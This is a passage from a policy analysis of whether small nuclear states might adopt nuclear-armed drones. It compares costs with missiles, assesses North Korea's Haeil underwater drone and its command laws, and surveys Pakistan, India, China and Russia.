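| MQ-4C Triton | $238 million | A large unarmed surveillance drone |
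| MQ-9B drone for India | About $113 million | One aircraft's share of a 2024 order for 31, with weapons and support |
| MQ-9 Reaper | $16–28 million | One aircraft |
| North Korean intercontinental missile | $20–30 million | One missile, without its nuclear warhead |
| North Korean short-range missile | $3–5 million | One missile, without its nuclear warhead |

A small nuclear state would be choosing between a drone and a missile, not between a drone and a much more expensive B-21. Twenty aircraft at the Reaper's price, enough to keep four in the air, would cost $320–560 million before fuel, crews or ground stations. For that money, North Korea could buy 10 to 28 intercontinental missiles, or at least 64 short-range ones. The comparison is crude because wages and accounting differ so much between the United States and North Korea, but it does not suggest that a drone would save money.

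When a nuclear-armed drone crashes, the loss of the warhead matters more than the loss of the airframe. SIPRI estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 assembled warheads. If North Korea kept four drones in the air at all times, each carrying one warhead, and lost one for every 100,000 hours flown, it would lose three or four warheads in a decade, or about 7 percent of that stockpile. At three times that loss rate, which is close to the US Air Force's 2023 rate of serious accidents in uncrewed aircraft, it would lose about a fifth of the stockpile.

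The waste of warheads could be worse in wartime. If, hypothetically, a drone had a 20 percent chance of reaching its target and a missile had an 80 percent chance, North Korea would need to put four warheads on drones to expect as many hits as from one on a missile. A drone would be a sensible use of a scarce warhead only if it were nearly as hard to stop as a missile.

### North Korea's Haeil

North Korea is the only small nuclear state that claims to have an uncrewed nuclear system other than missiles. On March 24, 2023, it unveiled an underwater drone called the Haeil. State media said the drone had been in development since 2012 and could destroy ports and naval groups with a "super-scale radioactive tsunami". They also reported that it cruised for more than 59 hours in one drill before its test warhead exploded.

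38 North's *North Korea's New "Unmanned Underwater Nuclear Attack Craft"* (2023) found that the photographs and data could not prove that the weapon existed, let alone performed as claimed. But it judged that North Korea could build one, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union had nuclear torpedoes in the 1950s. South Korea's military also saw signs of work on uncrewed submarines and assessed the work as still "at an elementary level".

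Some of the claimed figures for the Haeil are believable. In the second reported test, it covered 600 kilometres in 41 hours and 27 minutes, an average of 7.8 knots. 38 North compares this with the REMUS 620, a smaller American underwater drone that can travel 500 kilometres on batteries. The claimed tsunami is implausible. A warhead of the likely size, about 10 kilotons, would throw up as much as a million tons of radioactive water and badly contaminate a harbour, but it would do less damage than if it exploded in the air.

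The Haeil is a poor substitute for a missile. It is too slow to catch ships under way, and its range limits it to coastal targets in South Korea and southeastern Japan. It would take two days to travel 600 kilometres, which a ballistic missile would cover in less than ten minutes. During that time, allied ships and aircraft could hunt for it, and North Korea might be unable to call it off if the crisis ended. Land-based transmitters that could reach a submerged drone would probably not survive long in a war.

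38 North considers the Haeil better suited to late retaliation, perhaps as a "dead hand" weapon after a lost war. North Korea could hide it in a coastal shelter and launch it after its missiles were gone. It could reach Incheon, Busan and other large ports, though much of South Korea's population and industry is inland. Late retaliation is the best military argument for the Haeil, and it follows from fear of a disarming strike.

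North Korea also says that a ship can tow the Haeil out to sea. If the ship did so before anyone decided to attack, the drone would wait there with a live weapon, much like an aircraft on patrol. An enemy could find it more easily there than in a coastal shelter, and its owners would have more trouble sending it orders unless it stayed tethered to the ship.

Experts disagreed about whether it made sense to put a warhead on the Haeil, North Korea's underwater drone. In The Washington Times (2023), Ankit Panda, an American nuclear analyst, called it "ill-advised" to spend limited fissile material on the drone instead of on more mobile missiles. Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea, replied in effect that an underwater drone is easier to build because it does not have to survive re-entry into the atmosphere. Lankov's point explains why North Korea could build the Haeil, but Panda has the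 better argument about whether it should, because the country already had working missiles. Days after the unveiling, North Korea displayed one type of small warhead beside diagrams of eight delivery systems, including the Haeil, so a warhead placed in the drone would probably mean one fewer for a missile.

North Korean state media also reported a 1,000-kilometre test of a "Haeil-2" in April 2023 and, according to DW's *North Korea says it conducted underwater nuclear drone test* (2024), a test of the "Haeil-5-23" in January 2024. Army Recognition's *North Korea's claimed test of Haeil-5-23 underwater nuclear attack drone* (2024) reports that South Korea's presidential office suspected North Korea had exaggerated or invented the January test. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who oversees nuclear matters on the US Air Force's staff, did not mention the Haeil when he listed North Korea's strategic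 forces for Congress in April 2026. In *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, Gebara (2026) named four classes of ballistic missile, as well as claimed hypersonic weapons and rocket launchers that can reportedly carry nuclear warheads.

Prestige explains the Haeil at least as well as military need does. 38 North notes that North Korea's presentation of the weapon recalled Russia's much larger Poseidon, including the promise of a radioactive tsunami. It adds that North Korea may have gained most of the weapon's political value just by unveiling it.

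The North Korean navy's newest underwater weapon is a more ordinary one, a fast torpedo called the "Zam-2.0". State media announced a test in October 2026 (Sokolin, 2026, *North Korea tests new high-precision AI-equipped torpedo*). After a second test in November, state media said the navy would receive the torpedo from early 2027 (Zwirko, 2026, *North Korea says navy to deploy new 'high-speed torpedo' in early 2027*). Artificial intelligence might help a torpedo find a ship, but it does not make the torpedo a nuclear weapon or able to patrol.

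### North Korea's drones and its chain of command

North Korea's large aerial drones have no known nuclear role. 38 North's *Current Status of North Korea's Drone Program* (2025) describes the Saetbyol-4, unveiled in 2023, as the largest shown so far and clearly modelled on the American Global Hawk. State media call it a reconnaissance drone. The Saetbyol-9 is an attack drone that resembles the American Reaper. CSIS concludes that both copy the American airframes but lack their advanced equipment.

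38 North estimated from serial numbers that North Korea had at least two Saetbyol-4s and six Saetbyol-9s, according to The Asia Business Daily's *38 North Report Focuses on North Korea*. Two aircraft could not keep up a continuous patrol for long, but new hangars suggest that more are coming. A drone the size of a Reaper could in principle carry a small nuclear warhead. Horowitz and his colleagues cite a report that North Korea might use drones to scatter radioactive material over the South. Such an attack would require neither a nuclear warhead nor a large aircraft, but it would be far less destructive than a nuclear strike.

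North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 provides that if an attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan made in advance. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, interprets this as a warning against trying to kill Kim, an operation that South Korean and American forces have rehearsed, though the law is sometimes taken as a sign that Pyongyang would trust machines with its arsenal.

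The word "automatically" does not necessarily refer to a computer. 38 North's 2022 analysis notes that the same law creates a command organization to assist Kim "in the whole course" from decision to execution, which implies that people remain involved. They would probably carry out Kim's prepared order without reconsidering it. APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* expects the organization's role to be nominal, with Kim alone still in command. Either way, North Korea could follow the law using ordinary missile crews.

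Kim Jong Un's distrust of his officers seemed to make this automatic arrangement likely to last. 38 North cited the unusually high turnover among his senior commanders as evidence that he would not want to delegate. But North Korea's revised constitution appears to provide for delegating nuclear command to another official (Kim, Park and Reddy, 2026, *North Korea's amended constitution redefines borders and rejects reunification*). The revised text probably combines changes made in March 2026 with earlier ones (38 North, *Quick Take*, 2026).

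The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) suggests that the change responds to the threat of a decapitation strike. Under its Kill Chain plan, South Korea would hit North Korean launchers and command posts with precision missiles. If Kim's death would no longer stop a retaliatory strike, killing him would be less useful. The constitutional clause does not show what orders North Korean officers have received, but Kim had an interest in announcing it even if little has changed in practice.

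North Korea is also investing in crewed vessels. The Korea Times' *N. Korea fires strategic cruise missiles, possibly from nuclear attack submarine* (2026) reports that the country tested two types of cruise missile on October 14, possibly from the submarine Hero Kim Kun Ok. Park's *Construction on North Korean nuclear submarine’s hull in ‘final stage’* (2026) reports that South Korean military intelligence has assessed that the hull of a separate, nuclear-powered submarine is in the final stage of construction. The agency relied on images released by Pyongyang, which are weaker evidence than an independent sighting.

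A submarine's crew would carry nuclear weapons far from Kim and often out of radio contact, so he would have to trust it more than almost any other unit. If distrust of officers determined North Korea's choices, one would expect more drones like the Haeil and fewer submarines. Distrust has not been enough to make Kim give up crews, and he may instead rely on loyal crews, locks or political officers.

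### Pakistan and India

Neither Pakistan nor India is known to have proposed a nuclear-armed drone. Scharre named them because of their vulnerability and did not cite a programme in either country.

Pakistan has the stronger motive. It is a narrow country beside a much larger rival, and in May 2025 Indian missiles struck several of its air bases, including one near the army's headquarters in Rawalpindi. A nuclear-armed aircraft already in the air would have escaped that attack. But it would still have been close to Indian radar and air defences, since much of Pakistan lies within a few hundred kilometres of the border. For the same reason, Pakistan gains little from a drone's longer range.

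Pakistan already has other ways to protect its arsenal, including mobile ballistic missiles and nuclear-capable cruise missiles, and it has tested a cruise missile for launch from submarines. India has more, including crewed ballistic missile submarines. SIPRI estimated in 2025 that Pakistan had about 170 warheads and India about 180. Either country could spare a warhead more easily than North Korea could, but a drone carrying one might crash on the other's territory.

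In the same four-day conflict, each country sent large numbers of conventional drones against the other. India said Pakistan used 300 to 400 in a single night. Both governments therefore know how to use drones in a crisis, and neither retaliated with nuclear weapons. But each side was trying to shoot down the many aircraft in the sky, so conditions would have been bad for a drone carrying a nuclear bomb.

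An earlier accident is a better guide to what could go wrong. On March 9, 2022, India accidentally launched an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed, killing nobody. India waited two days to admit the mistake publicly and later dismissed three air force officers. Pakistan did not fire back, but it might have been less patient if the wreck had contained a nuclear warhead.

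Pakistan also has a version of the delegation problem. It keeps its nuclear weapons under a central command authority, but it has developed a short-range missile, the Nasr, for use against Indian troops on the battlefield. The missile is useful only if it is close to the front and ready in time, so commanders might press for early authority to fire it. A drone could wait farther back and would not have to be handed to a front-line unit, but Pakistan's leaders would have to trust a radio link to work in the middle of a battle instead of trusting a field officer.

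### China

China is no longer a small nuclear power. Gebara told Congress that China had more than 600 deliverable warheads and was on pace for more than 1,000 by 2030. It also has the industry to build an uncrewed bomber. In 2025, The War Zone reported that satellite images of a test base at Malan, in Xinjiang, showed a flying-wing aircraft with a wingspan of about 52 metres, close to that of a B-2. Analysts think the aircraft is uncrewed and probably meant for surveillance. No public evidence links it to nuclear weapons.

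China relies on crewed aircraft for nuclear missions. Its H-6N bomber carries an air-launched ballistic missile, which Gebara considers well suited to a small nuclear warhead. The bomber is old and not stealthy, but it can stay outside air defences while the missile flies through them. Davis (2026), in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, also mentions the H-20, a new bomber that China has announced but not yet shown flying.

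China worries that it might miss a real attack, which gives it a reason to want nuclear weapons that an attacker cannot reach. It has responded mainly with more missiles and faster warning. According to Gebara, it has probably loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields and is moving toward launching them on warning of an attack. That policy has its own dangers, but it has not required a drone patrol.

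Outsiders would probably find it hard to detect a Chinese decision to arm a drone with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders have long kept nuclear warheads under tight central control, usually apart from the missiles, and they publish very little about their forces. A large stealthy drone with a bomb bay would look much the same whether its designers meant it for conventional or nuclear bombs. China has both nuclear weapons and the drone technology and has shown no sign of combining them, but the lack of any sign is weaker evidence that it has not done so than it would be in the United States.

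### Russia's pilotless bomber

Russia is weaker than the United States in conventional arms but has far more nuclear warheads than any of the Asian powers. According to Horowitz and his colleagues, Russian leaders fear that American precision weapons could destroy part of their arsenal and that missile defences could stop much of the rest. Russia can therefore tolerate the loss of a warhead and has a reason to try unusual ways of delivering one.

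In 2012, Lieutenant General Anatoly Zhikharev, who commanded Russia's long-range bombers, said that Moscow was considering a "pilotless" nuclear bomber, CNAS reports. The aircraft would come after the PAK DA, Russia's planned crewed stealth bomber. Zhikharev gave its date as "around 2040-2050", according to Gizmodo's *Russia’s Unmanned Strategic Nuclear Bomber Is a Really Terrible Idea*.

Another commander, Lieutenant General Sergey Kobylash, told a newspaper in December 2019 that Russia would have an uncrewed strategic bomber by 2040. He did not explicitly say it would carry nuclear weapons, according to C4ISRNET, though carrying them is one of the main jobs of a Russian strategic bomber. Russia had no armed drones in regular service at the time.

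Two commanders said much the same thing seven years apart, which suggests that the idea had some support in the Russian air force but does not amount to a programme. The PAK DA, which Gizmodo expected in the mid-2020s and C4ISRNET's expert in about 2027, is not publicly known to have flown. Russia has since shot down its own S-70 stealth drone over Ukraine, apparently after losing control of it. Russia still has a great deal of work to do before it could field an uncrewed successor to the PAK DA.

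Russia has moved faster with one-way weapons. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin announced successful tests of the nuclear-powered Burevestnik missile and Poseidon torpedo. Russian officials said the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. Both weapons can take long routes around missile defences.

Poseidon can threaten ports and ships, but despite its long range it cannot threaten command centres or missile fields far inland. Horowitz and his co-authors therefore think it adds only marginally to Russia's ability to retaliate, though they say the benefit could be larger between countries whose important targets lie near the coast. Russia can accept a modest benefit because it has thousands of other warheads, but a state with 50 warheads would have to give up something more useful to build such a weapon.

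### The 2017 warning in December 2026

More than nine years after the CNAS warning, no state is publicly known to operate a nuclear-armed uncrewed aircraft, and no government has announced that it is building one.

| State | Claims about uncrewed nuclear systems, apart from ordinary missiles | What outsiders have seen | How it mainly protects its arsenal |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Haeil underwater drone | Photographs of a torpedo-like craft; no independent proof of its performance | Mobile missiles, with submarines under construction |
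| Pakistan | None known | Conventional drones in combat | Mobile missiles |
| India | None known | Conventional drones in combat | Mobile missiles and submarines |
| China | None known | Very large drones with no known nuclear role | Silos, mobile missiles and submarines |
| Russia | Pilotless bomber around 2040; Poseidon; Burevestnik | No uncrewed bomber; Poseidon and Burevestnik in development | Silos, mobile missiles and submarines |

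The warning holds up better if it covers more than aircraft. Catalano Ewers and her colleagues asked the Pentagon to study nuclear-capable "uninhabited vehicles", a term broad enough to include the Haeil and Poseidon. They were right that other governments might be less reluctant than the United States to use uncrewed nuclear delivery. When they wrote, the only relevant dates were decades away. Russian generals expected an aircraft around 2040, so nine years is too short to rule one out.

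The suggestion that countries without long-range bombers have more to gain from uncrewed delivery has held up less well. North Korea fits this description best, but it has spent heavily on missiles and submarines, and the underwater drone it has shown is of doubtful value. Countries without bombers usually also lack the stealth technology and spare warheads that a drone patrol needs. They do have ballistic missiles, which reach their targets in minutes and do not depend on a radio link after launch.

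That could change if missile defences improved enough to make a small missile force look unreliable, or if a stronger ally supplied the missing technology. Davis told the Senate in April 2026 that Russia and North Korea were producing drones together and cooperating on space technology. He did not connect this with nuclear delivery, but better engines, navigation and satellite links would remove some of the practical obstacles to a North Korean nuclear-armed drone, even if Pyongyang acquired them for reconnaissance or conventional attacks.
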